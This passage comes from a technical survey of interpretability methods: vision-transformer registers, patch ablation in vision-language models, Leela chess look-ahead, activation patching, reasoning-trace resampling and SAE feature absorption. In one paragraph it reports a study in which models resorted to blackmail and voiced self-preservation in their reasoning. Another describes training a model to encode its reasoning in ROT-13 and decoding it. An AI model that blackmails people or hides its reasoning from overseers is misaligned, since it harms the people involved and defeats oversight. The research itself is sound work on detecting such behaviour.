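Darcet and colleagues added *registers* to give the model somewhere else to put this information. Registers are learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image and are discarded at the end. Models trained with them had no high-norm patches in their output. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet barely changed (84.3% to 84.8%), but the score of an algorithm that finds objects by comparing patch vectors rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one set of photographs. With OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned images, the same algorithm's score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

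Two years later, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) obtained much the same effect without retraining in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. In an OpenCLIP model, they traced the high-norm patches to fewer than ten feed-forward neurons. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a position of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The large vector appeared at the chosen position, and they could arrange several in the shape of a heart. They could also move the vector out of the image and into an added token that started as a vector of zeros.

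In DINOv2, a probe on that added token identified the ImageNet category 84.5% of the time, the same as a probe on the original high-norm patches. A probe on the central patch was correct 73.3% of the time. Information about the whole image seems to collect wherever the large vector is. Moving large vectors also suppresses local content. When Jiang and colleagues moved them onto misleading words written on a picture, the model became considerably harder to fool.

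It is less clear how much the model depends on the information stored there. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons instead of moving their activity, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20%, so the large vectors matter. But they also report that an attention bias can replace a token. If a bias that is the same for every image is enough, the model mainly needs a sink, and the image information that probes find there may be partly a by-product.

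Studies also differ in what they count as an outlier. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) labels the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers, so it finds some even in a model where no vector is unusually long. The model in *VGGT-Ω* (2026) is designed to use registers to pass information between several images, and it keeps them for later tasks instead of discarding them.

### What happens when an object's patches are removed

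In LLaVA, a small network called an adapter converts the encoder's 576 patch vectors into inputs for a language model, which receives them before the user's question. The model's answers might depend mainly on high-norm background patches, since these hold information about the whole image. Neo, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) by replacing selected patch vectors, just before they entered the language model, with an average computed from 50,000 images.

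The experiment used 4,318 photographs, each containing a small, clearly identifiable object. Because a model can guess an object from context, such as a keyboard from a desk, the set includes only photographs in which the model stopped reporting the object once noise covered it. The table shows how often a correct response became wrong. The question-answering figures come from a separate set of 100 images.

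| Vectors replaced | Average number | Describing the image | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's patches | 12.6 | 33% | 33% |
| The object's patches and their immediate neighbours | 33.4 | 72% | 87% |
| Patches with the highest gradient-based importance | 40 | 49% | 50% |
| Random patches | 40 | 2% | 0% |
| High-norm patches | 3.1 | 5% | 3% |

The object's identity is concentrated in and around its own patches, and the model relies very little on the high-norm patches. When only the object's patches were replaced, two-thirds of the correct responses still stayed correct. The ring of patches around the object contains enough information for the model to recognise many objects, even though it shows mostly background.

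*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) repeated the test on two sizes of LLaVA 1.5 and on InternVL3.5 8B. In InternVL, replacing the object's patches cut the success rate for naming it from 83% to 33%, and the score for drawing a box around it from 73 to 11. Replacing the high-norm patches changed neither result.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also shuffled the vectors within the object's outline, so that features of an eye might appear below a mouth. In the smaller LLaVA model this had no effect on the box, which suggests that the model finds an object's extent by checking which patches belong to it, however they are arranged. They describe this as a general mechanism, but InternVL's score fell from 73 to 38 under the same shuffle, so the arrangement matters in that model. Object naming still worked even when they shuffled the vectors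 across the entire image.

Questions about spatial relations seem to depend less on the object's own patches. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Liu and colleagues replaced the patches of one of two objects with average vectors. The score for locating that object fell from 84.5 to 19.6, but accuracy on relations between the two objects, such as "left of" or "behind", fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can judge a relation without precise locations. However, the replaced patches still mark where the object was, and the other object is still visible, so the model may have inferred the relation from those. Results from the LLaVA models don't resolve this, because even with nothing removed the smaller model scored 25%, which is chance level for four options, and the larger one only 40%.

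### A summary in the question

These tests all remove information as it enters the language model, so they don't show where it goes next. When Neo and colleagues left the patches intact but stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the object and its neighbours in every layer, LLaVA kept 67% of its performance. Some of the information must therefore have reached the last token through other positions.

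The words of the user's request are one such route. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for each of 80 photographs. The request made up less than 5% of the tokens but received over 60% of the attention from the reply. They then blocked attention in two ways and compared the objects in the new description with those in the original, using an F1 score, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for no overlap. The highest achievable score was about 0.8 in practice, because the language model doing the comparison was inconsistent.

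The score was 0.4 when the reply could not attend to the image at all. All the visual information then had to pass through the request, and the model still mentioned the main objects but lost details. For example, it mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel it was standing on, and it described a marine's white cap as black. The score was zero when the request could not attend to the image, even though the reply still could.

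The score of zero may be weak evidence of how much of the scene the tokens in the request normally summarise. In the examples that Kaduri and colleagues print, the model's output is an apology that it can't describe images. The model may attempt a description only if those tokens encode that an image is present. The score of 0.4 is better evidence that the tokens summarise the scene.

The model retrieves details from the image patches themselves. Descriptions were almost as good as normal when the reply could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40. In the best of these layers, attention from the word for an object peaked within one patch of that object about 73% of the time.

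The two studies are compatible, since Neo and colleagues' replacements also remove whatever the request's tokens could have copied from the object. The language model first receives most of the information about an object in that object's patches, and the request's tokens later hold a rough copy of it.

Other models rely on a single token. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studied Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch to produce both text and images. In Chameleon 7B, preventing the text from attending to the marker at the end of the image lowered a caption score from 0.48 to 0.04, while blocking all the image's patches lowered it only to 0.27. The reverse was true of a newer LLaVA model, which normally scored 0.98. Blocking the end marker lowered its score only to 0.97, while blocking the patches lowered it to 0.01.

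Activation patching confirmed the difference. Replacing the marker's vector with one from a picture of another animal made the second animal the more likely answer about 90% of the time in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but had no effect in LLaVA. The marker has no visual content and comes right after the image, much like the comma after a clause. Serra and colleagues also weakened the dependence by hiding the marker during further training, which forced Chameleon-type models to send the information through other tokens.

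### A future move on a chessboard

In a chess network, a position can represent something that hasn't happened yet. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program whose network is a transformer with 64 positions, one for each square, and no causal mask. The network takes the current board and outputs a probability for every legal move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the program's usual search through possible continuations.

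In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. If the network chooses the knight move because of the mate that follows, it should represent the rook's move somewhere in its activations, and the activations at h4 are a natural place to look.

Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's, so that the change would matter mainly to deeper calculation. They then patched vectors from the changed board into the original run, one square and layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's target and the changed square, the most influential other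 square reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's target to the first move's target, where the network uses it. Zeroing that one attention weight, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe that compares pairs of squares found the third move's target with 92% accuracy, against 15% on an untrained network.

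These results come from 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and the weaker network doesn't. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the layer-12 head matters most in these same-square puzzles, and that other kinds depend on different heads or on no single head. It also found effects at the target of the fifth move in some puzzles. Probes could read the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they were distinct from the squares of the player's moves.

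Even information that the network uses doesn't always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer already favours the winning move but the final output doesn't. The third move's target square mattered here too, and probes could identify the move with up to 79% accuracy. Late layers then shifted towards safer play. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

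### Reading a heat map

Researchers often display results like these as a heat map, which colours each patch or square by a number computed there. The number may be the length of the vector, the attention that position receives, a feature's activation, a probe's output or the effect of patching. Maps of these different quantities can look alike but have to be interpreted differently.

A map of vector lengths can show high values over an empty wall, and Jiang and colleagues could move those high values at will. Attention maps can be similarly misleading. In the middle and late layers of Chameleon, the last image patch received 66–86% of the text's attention to the image, yet its vector contained almost no information about what the picture showed.

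Feature maps help show what a feature responds to. In *Chessformer* (2026), many features were strongest on the squares involved in a fork or a pin, and some made sense only when their activations were shown on individual squares. The maps don't show whether the model uses a feature at those squares. The same limit applies to maps of probe outputs. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image model trained to draw chess moves. A probe on this model identified the squares of later moves better than a probe given the board and the correct first move. This is good evidence that training added information about later moves, but the model might draw its move without using that information.

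A patching map measures an effect on the output, but only for one layer and one kind of change. In the knight puzzle, the square with the largest effect in an early layer is h6, where Jenner and colleagues altered the board. It is h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. Someone who saw only the late-layer map would conclude that Leela computes nothing beyond the knight's move. Because patching changes one square at a time, it can also miss information that the network stores in several places.

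Dark areas on a map of the image need as much care, because the map leaves out the class token, the registers, the end-of-image marker and the user's request, any of which may hold information the patches seem to lack. A patch's vector can also stop describing what the patch shows. Neo and colleagues converted LLaVA's patch vectors into vocabulary scores and found that, in the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of an object's patches gave the object's name. In Qwen2-VL 2B, only 6.5% did. In a picture of apples, some background patches gave numbers, possibly the number of apples. Replacing those patches at the input didn't change the description, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions.

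One response is to train the model so that its maps are easier to read. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a training term that rewards the model when a patch showing a cat predicts the word "cat" in later layers. The resulting maps match the image better, but they describe the retrained model, so they can't show where the original model stored information about the cat.

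## Testing which position the model uses

The experiments in the earlier sections combine a few basic interventions. To find which position drives an output, a researcher can apply them in order, first patching every position and layer in turn, then blocking attention between the positions that seem to matter, and finally patching a single path between two of them.

### A pair of prompts and a score

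The Space Needle and Willis Tower prompts suit this test because they differ only in the landmark. The model would probably begin either reply with "The", so the researcher writes the start of the reply, "The landmark is in", at positions 22 to 25. The next token should then be the city.

The pair of prompts determines what the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates information about the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version locates information about the language. The test doesn't detect anything the model does the same way for both prompts, such as preparing to name a place, so it's worth trying several pairs.

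Meng and colleagues used random noise instead of a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that slightly weaker noise can let the model recover the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that the corruption method and the score can both change the results, and recommends replacing tokens instead of adding noise.

For the score, let $D$ be the logit for "Chicago" minus the logit for "Seattle". The effect of copying a vector from the Willis Tower run into the Space Needle run is

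$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Needle}}}{D_{\text{Willis}} - D_{\text{Needle}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the other prompt's. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses the same ratio. If $D$ is −6 for the Space Needle and 6 for the Willis Tower, a patch that brings it to 5.4 scores 11.4/12 = 0.95.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also advise checking each logit separately, because a patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit for "Seattle" without raising the logit for "Chicago".

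### Sweeping over layers and positions

The scores below are invented, for a model with 32 layers. Each one comes from replacing a single vector.

| After layer | 6, "Space" | 7, "Needle" | 10, full stop | 21, newline | 25, "in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
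| 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

After layer 1, the model hasn't combined the two parts of the name. Replacing one part gives a mixture such as "Space Tower", so neither patch has the full effect. By layer 8, the vector at "Needle" represents the whole landmark. By layer 16, the score for patching "Needle" has dropped to 0.58, because the model has copied some of the information to other positions and the patch can't change those copies. One copy seems to be at the full stop. By layer 24, most of the information has reached "in", where the model produces the answer.

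The scores at "Needle" fall because fewer layers remain to read the vector there. The city may still be in it. The bottom row would look the same in any model, because the prediction comes only from the final layer's vector at the last position. The newline's scores are more informative because they show that changing the vector there has almost no effect on the answer, even though a probe might well decode "Seattle" from it.

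### Blocking attention

In this example, "in" seems to read the landmark somewhere between layers 8 and 24, partly through the full stop. Attention knockout can test this by stopping position 25 from attending to position 7 in a window of layers, such as 12 to 16, then sliding the window up or down. If the model stops favouring "Seattle", position 25 needed to read "Needle" directly in those layers.

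Blocking any attention may do some damage, so the test needs controls. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocked certain heads from attending from a cultural identity to an associated item. One control blocked attention from an unassociated identity to the item. The other blocked the original link in the same number of heads, chosen at random from the same layers.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, applied the method to Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between written options. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model scores the option. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name instead of the description on 67% of 320 questions. They then blocked each marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28. The figure fell to 16%,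 while accuracy on the original questions stayed at 90%. Blocking the markers from attending to the question, the text or the other options made no difference.

Patching identified the same part of the network. Inserting marker vectors from the original question restored the right choice in the altered one from layer 16 onwards, while vectors from the description, question or text did not. Khan and colleagues had predicted that the relevant layers would be in the first third of the network. Probes could already read the name at the marker in layer 0, so they didn't show where the model used it. Testing heads one at a time wouldn't have given a clear answer either, since no single head changed the result by more than 9 points.

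Blocking attention to a position doesn't show which of its contents matter. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studies how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. When the model has to choose between a code and a similar one that it has already mentioned, one attention head attends to the earlier mention. Blocking that attention typically removed the head's whole effect on the choice, while blocking its attention to other codes removed none of it. But replacing the earlier mention with meaningless filler weakened the choice about as much as replacing it with an unrelated code. Both edits may have weakened the choice by disrupting the text, so the experiment doesn't establish that the head uses the earlier code's identity.

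### Patching one path

Path patching traces information from a source through an attention head to a destination. Ma and Rui used this two-run test to trace a rhyme through attention heads in Gemma 3 27B. For the Space Needle prompt, the researcher replaces only the vector at "Needle" in the first run with the one from the Willis Tower prompt, and saves a chosen head's output at "in". She then inserts that output into a second run that is otherwise unchanged.

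If the model now shifts towards "Chicago", the information can travel from "Needle" through that head to "in". The first run also changes the full stop, which the head might also read. To measure only the direct path, the researcher must hold the other positions at their original values during that run.

The method can also distinguish a head that passes the information on from one that only strengthens or weakens the signal while the information reaches the output by a different route. These two cases look identical in ordinary patching.

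### Necessary or sufficient

A vector can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination of the two words. The second prompt in their example consists of random words.

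Copying vectors from the random prompt into the original tests necessity. Replacing either word's starting vector, the head's output or the neuron's output breaks the completion, so all four are necessary. Copying in the other direction tests sufficiency, and only the neuron's output restores "Prize" by itself. It is sufficient because it already contains the result of the earlier steps, much as the vector at "in" does after layer 32, so this test doesn't show that the neuron computes the completion alone.

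If two positions hold spare copies of the same fact, the results reverse. Restoring either copy is enough, but damaging one changes little.

### How the tests mislead

Replacing a vector with zeros is the simplest way to test necessity, but as with the zeroed punctuation in Chauhan and colleagues' study, a drop in accuracy may only reflect how unusual a zero vector is. An average vector is somewhat better, and one from a matched prompt is usually better still. Even averages can break a model if there are too many of them. When Saha Roy kept only the most important heads for a choice and replaced the outputs of about 1,560 others with their averages, the choice reversed. Copying a small set of heads into a different patient's summary, which leaves the rest of the model working, was enough to restore most of the choice.

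Information can also flow around the position that the researcher changes. The token "in" can attend to both "Needle" and the full stop, so patching only the full stop or blocking only attention to "Needle" leaves the other route open. Information also bypassed the block when Neo and colleagues stopped LLaVA's last token from attending to an object. The remedy is to block several routes, first separately and then together.

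Redundant copies of information can also make a position look unnecessary when the model does use it. Some heads become active only when another head is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backup heads made up for about 70% of the loss, so the original head appeared less than a third as important as it was. Testing whether each copy is sufficient on its own, or intervening on several at once, can reveal the redundancy.

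Khan and colleagues also trained a version of Laya on questions with scrambled names, and it followed the name only 11% of the time. When they blocked its markers from reading the descriptions, it followed the name on more than half of the questions. The model therefore still read the name, but the description normally outweighed it.

Steering can produce an effect through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention, including patching, often push vectors outside their natural range, which can activate otherwise dormant pathways. The usual precautions are to keep the steering strength within the range found on real prompts, compare the effect with that of random directions, and check whether removing the feature has the opposite effect.

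Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models to test how easily researchers could detect interventions that succeed through them. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond to an intervention. Measuring how far the altered vector lay from normal ones didn't identify the interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway. On one of two tasks, these interventions produced vectors closer to normal than the other interventions did.

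Liu and Chen had more success with a check that limits each later neuron to its range in ordinary runs that give the same answer, then tests whether the intervention still works. In unmodified models, at most 0.2% of successes from full-vector patching and average-difference steering depended strongly on neurons outside that range. Directions found by optimisation carried a higher risk of this dependence. When they excluded the main directions of variation from the search in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on such neurons.

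The low rates for ordinary patches are encouraging, but the check has large gaps. It detected 80–94% of the successes that relied on planted pathways when individual neuron values were unusual, but almost none when only the combination of values was unusual. It also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway through attention or another token.

### Brackets: decodable, but is it used?

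In natural text, researchers rarely know which quantities a model should compute. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) avoided this problem by training tiny models, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

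They examined the depth of nesting, the distance between two brackets in the nested structure, and the identity of the opening bracket to be closed. They measured accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart, where the models scored 98% or more.

| Quantity | Probe result | Intervention | Change in accuracy | Random equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Correlation of 0.67 | Remove the probe's direction | None | – |
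| Distance | Correlation of 0.35 | Remove two of the probe's dimensions | None | −20 points |
| Opener to close | 100% correct | Block attention to that opener | −97 points | −1 point |

Probes can decode all three quantities, but only the last intervention had much effect. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models depend much more on attention to the correct opener than on the directions the probes found.

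That contrast partly reflects the different types of intervention. Removing the probe's direction for the opener's identity, instead of blocking attention, again did much less damage. The timing may matter too. The probes read the final layer's output, and if the directions were also removed there, this happened after all the attention steps. The removals could then show that the output doesn't need depth or distance, but not whether attention had used them to find the opener.

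A further test suggests that it had. Removing the probes' directions from the queries and keys lowered the attention on the right opener by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1. This test had no random comparison, and it removed 8 to 32 of the models' 64 dimensions, so part of the drop may come from general damage.

Patching located the retrieval in the second layer's attention. Restoring the original vector before that step recovered none of the correct answers, and restoring it afterwards recovered all of them. Only the first result shows when the information arrives. The second was guaranteed, because no information moves between positions after the last attention step.

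Sharma and colleagues used the same design on four models trained to make a verb agree with its subject, blocking the verb's attention to the subject in the second layer. Accuracy fell to chance in three models. The fourth failed only when they blocked attention in both layers, because it already read the subject partly in the first. Models with identical architecture and training data can therefore use different routes.

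### Decisions made during long reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so it can store a decision in the words it writes as well as in its activations. Patching every position takes a lot of compute, so researchers often look first for the point where the decision becomes fixed.

Saha Roy did this by forcing early answers. Diagnosis codes such as N18.9 begin with a letter for the broad area of medicine, and Qwen3-14B writes the letter as a separate token. The method cuts the reasoning off at an earlier position $p$, adds "So the code here is", and measures the margin $m(p)$ by which the model prefers the letter it eventually wrote to all the others combined. It moves the cut back in steps of eight tokens until the margin falls below 2, which corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1, and then finds the exact token. The result is the earliest position from which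 the choice stays fixed:

$$p^* = \min\{\,p : m(p') \ge 2 \text{ for every tested } p' \text{ from } p \text{ up to the code}\,\}$$

For 36% of 2,064 codes, this point lay in the reasoning written since the previous code, typically 7 tokens before the letter, and was often a word from the code's own description. Two other wordings of the added phrase gave medians of 7 and 8 tokens. For another 29% of codes, the letter was already fixed when the model wrote an earlier code. The method failed for 32%, because the forced answer wasn't decisive even just before the letter.

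A model that can give an answer when forced hasn't necessarily decided on it. Saha Roy identified 16 heads that contributed to the forced answer and disabled them over the 64 tokens up to $p^*$. The forced margin typically fell by 4.5. With the original text left to continue, the margin at the actual letter fell by only 0.8, and 4% of choices changed. Swapping the vector at the code token for one from another code began to determine the letter only from layer 24 of 40. The model seems to work out the letter largely afresh from the text when it writes the code. (The test may understate the effect of the disabled heads, because the words between $p^*$ and the code stayed the same. Without those heads, the model might have written different words.)

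A forced answer also doesn't show that the information is at the cut. As *Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes, the model can still read every earlier position and combine what it finds before it answers.

Other studies force a complete answer after each reasoning step. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) closes the reasoning with its end marker and asks for the answer, so that answers can be compared across steps. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used a related method based on answer logits and found that the answer often settles in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model had the right answer after the first step on fewer than 5% of the problems it eventually solved. This is compatible with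 the previous finding, since an answer can settle after the first step but long before the last.

Forcing a model to answer early can miss the sentence that leads it to the right answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, overlooking a leading zero. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually leads to the right answer, 19. If forced to answer at sentence 13, the model is still wrong because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

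Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model carry on. For each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. From the second group they used only those in which $T_i$ differed in meaning. The sentence's importance is the difference (KL divergence) between the two distributions of final answers:

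$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when $S_i$ stays, and $A'$ is the final answer when $T_i$ replaces it. By this measure, sentence 13 sharply raises the chance of a correct answer. Across 20 solutions to ten maths problems, sentences that make plans or reconsider earlier steps scored highest under resampling, while calculations scored highest under forcing.

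Forcing shows which answer the text so far supports, at a resolution of about one token, and takes little compute. Resampling shows how a sentence changes the reasoning that follows, but takes far more compute because it uses 100 continuations per sentence.

Redundancy is also a problem for resampling, because the model may write a removed idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the text. In a scenario where models resorted to blackmail, statements about self-preservation disappeared after a few attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision, while removing planning sentences changed it more. They also found that inserting handwritten sentences changed decisions much less than inserting sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated in context. As with zeroed vectors, an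 edit that the model would not produce itself can give a misleading result.

Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking measures what later tokens read directly from a sentence, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. Neither method identifies which token in a sentence later positions read, but once resampling has found an important sentence, a patching sweep over its tokens could.

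## Reading features and probes by position

Patching every position and layer takes a lot of work, so people more often look at a model's activations as highlighted tokens in a text, or as a single probe score for a whole passage. Both depend on which positions the activations come from and are easy to misread.

### What an active feature can mean

Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a feature labelled "fraud", and it is active at the full stop in "The treasurer moved the money to his brother's account." There are at least four possible explanations:

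- The feature responds to full stops, and the label is wrong.
- The full stop holds a summary of the sentence.
- The model is preparing to write about fraud next.
- The activity is an artefact, for example of a very large vector that scores highly on many features.

Three comparisons help to separate them.

| Explanation | New sentence, same full stop | Same sentence, new instruction at the start | Cosine with the feature |
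|---|---|---|---|
| The token's own meaning | Little change | Little change | Well above chance |
| Summary of earlier text | Activity changes | Little change | Well above chance |
| Preparation for later text | Changes if the likely continuation does | Activity changes | Well above chance |
| Artefact of a large vector | Little change | Little change | Near zero |

The new instruction might be "After the first sentence, talk only about the weather." It has to come at the start because the causal mask stops anything after the full stop from changing the vector there. For the same reason, if the model continues the text many times, all the continuations share the same vector at the full stop, so comparing those that mention fraud with those that don't doesn't help.

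The table is only a guide, because an instruction can also change how the model interprets the sentence, and several explanations may be true at once. For example, Maar and colleagues' rhyme feature in Gemma 2 9B describes the token itself at a rhyming word, but at the newline it looks more like preparation.

### Activity where the concept appears

Sometimes a feature is active where a reader would expect it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that track the first letter of a word. One feature in layer 3 was active at the positions of most words beginning with "S". As a test for the letter, it had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The model doesn't need any other text to work out the first letter, because it depends only on the token.

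A token's identity generally has a strong effect on its own vector. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) simulated an ordinary typo by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, then measured how far the vectors turned in three open models. The vector at the altered token turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, and the vector ten tokens later turned less than 15% as far.

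Reading activations token by token can reveal words that a model writes only in code. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". They then used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from a middle layer by the model's output matrix to see which words it makes most likely. While the model was writing an encoded word, the lens often showed its English equivalent, most reliably around layer 58. Another language model could use these readings to reconstruct the reasoning fairly accurately.

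Fang and Marks point out that this model had learned the code from a small amount of extra training on translated English text. A model that developed its own code might not keep the English word so close to the encoded one.

### Labels from highlighted examples

SAEs have too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model usually labels them. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, labelled 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small model. For each feature, they collected the 16 contexts in which it was most active, put the active token between double angle brackets, and asked GPT-5 mini for a short description of what the feature captures.

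One feature was labelled as representing sentence endings, such as full stops and ellipses. The label may be right, but this procedure is poorly suited to detecting an error. Sixteen highlighted full stops look alike, and the request directs the labelling model's attention to the highlighted token. If the feature were active mainly at full stops after reports of a death, the evidence would be in the rest of the sentence, and "punctuation" would still seem a good summary of the highlights.

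To check whether a feature labelled as punctuation instead follows the content of the sentence, a researcher could write 50 sentences on different subjects, with five paraphrases of each, and record the feature at every full stop. If its activity differs between subjects but hardly changes between paraphrases, it follows the content. If its activity is about the same at every full stop, the result supports the punctuation label.

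Some of the labels seem to describe the highlighting. One is for interface commands "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and another includes emojis and arrows inside such brackets. The original texts may have contained a few of these brackets, but the labelling procedure added them to every example, so the procedure is the more likely source.

A feature's strongest examples are a tiny sample of its activations. If it is active on 20,000 tokens, the top 16 are 0.08% of them. Those 16 may share a narrow theme that the others lack, which would make a label based on them too specific. They also don't show where the feature should have been active but wasn't. A better test is to give someone the label and a mix of tokens on which the feature is strongly active, weakly active or inactive, and ask them to predict which is which.

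### When a feature is silent

The "S" feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on most words beginning with "S" but inactive on "short", even though the model could spell "short" and a linear probe at that token detected the letter. Chanin and colleagues traced the information to another feature, which responds to "short" in its various forms. They use the term *feature absorption* for cases where a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role and the general feature stays inactive.

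Sparsity training makes this worthwhile. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for everything else distinctive about "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The vector at "short" is then $s + w$. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

$$1 \cdot s + 1 \cdot w \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{s + w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first uses two features with a total activity of 2, while the second gives the same result using one feature with an activity of about 1.41. If training penalises total activity, the second has a lower penalty, as long as the general "S" feature switches off for this word. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a setup like this, and they detected it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in SAEs that were larger or had fewer features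 active at once.

The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for "S", about a fifth of the general feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the letter's direction. When Chanin and colleagues set it to zero, the model's preference for the right letter fell far more than when they zeroed any other feature. After they removed the letter's direction from the "short" feature, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

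A researcher who has a probe direction $p$ can therefore add up what all the active features contribute to it, instead of checking only the one with the right label:

$$\sum_f z_f\,(d_f \cdot p)$$

Here $z_f$ is the activity of feature $f$ and $d_f$ is its direction. If the sum is large while the labelled feature is inactive, absorption is a likely reason. This matters most when someone plans to use a feature to flag behaviour such as deception, because the cases it misses may follow no obvious pattern.

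Chanin and colleagues could measure absorption only up to layer 17 of 26, because in later layers attention has already copied the letter to the prompt's final token. Changing features at the word itself then has little effect on the answer.

A feature can also be silent because ordinary SAEs treat the vectors in a text as independent samples. Shuffling all the training vectors between texts would leave the objective unchanged, so an SAE can't learn that a text in English at one token will almost certainly be in English at the next. It has to represent the language again at every position and incurs the sparsity penalty each time.

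For a simplified case, suppose a property has strength $c$ at some position, and its feature's direction is perpendicular to the others. The best activity $z$ for the feature minimises

$$(c - z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad z = \max\left(0,\; c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

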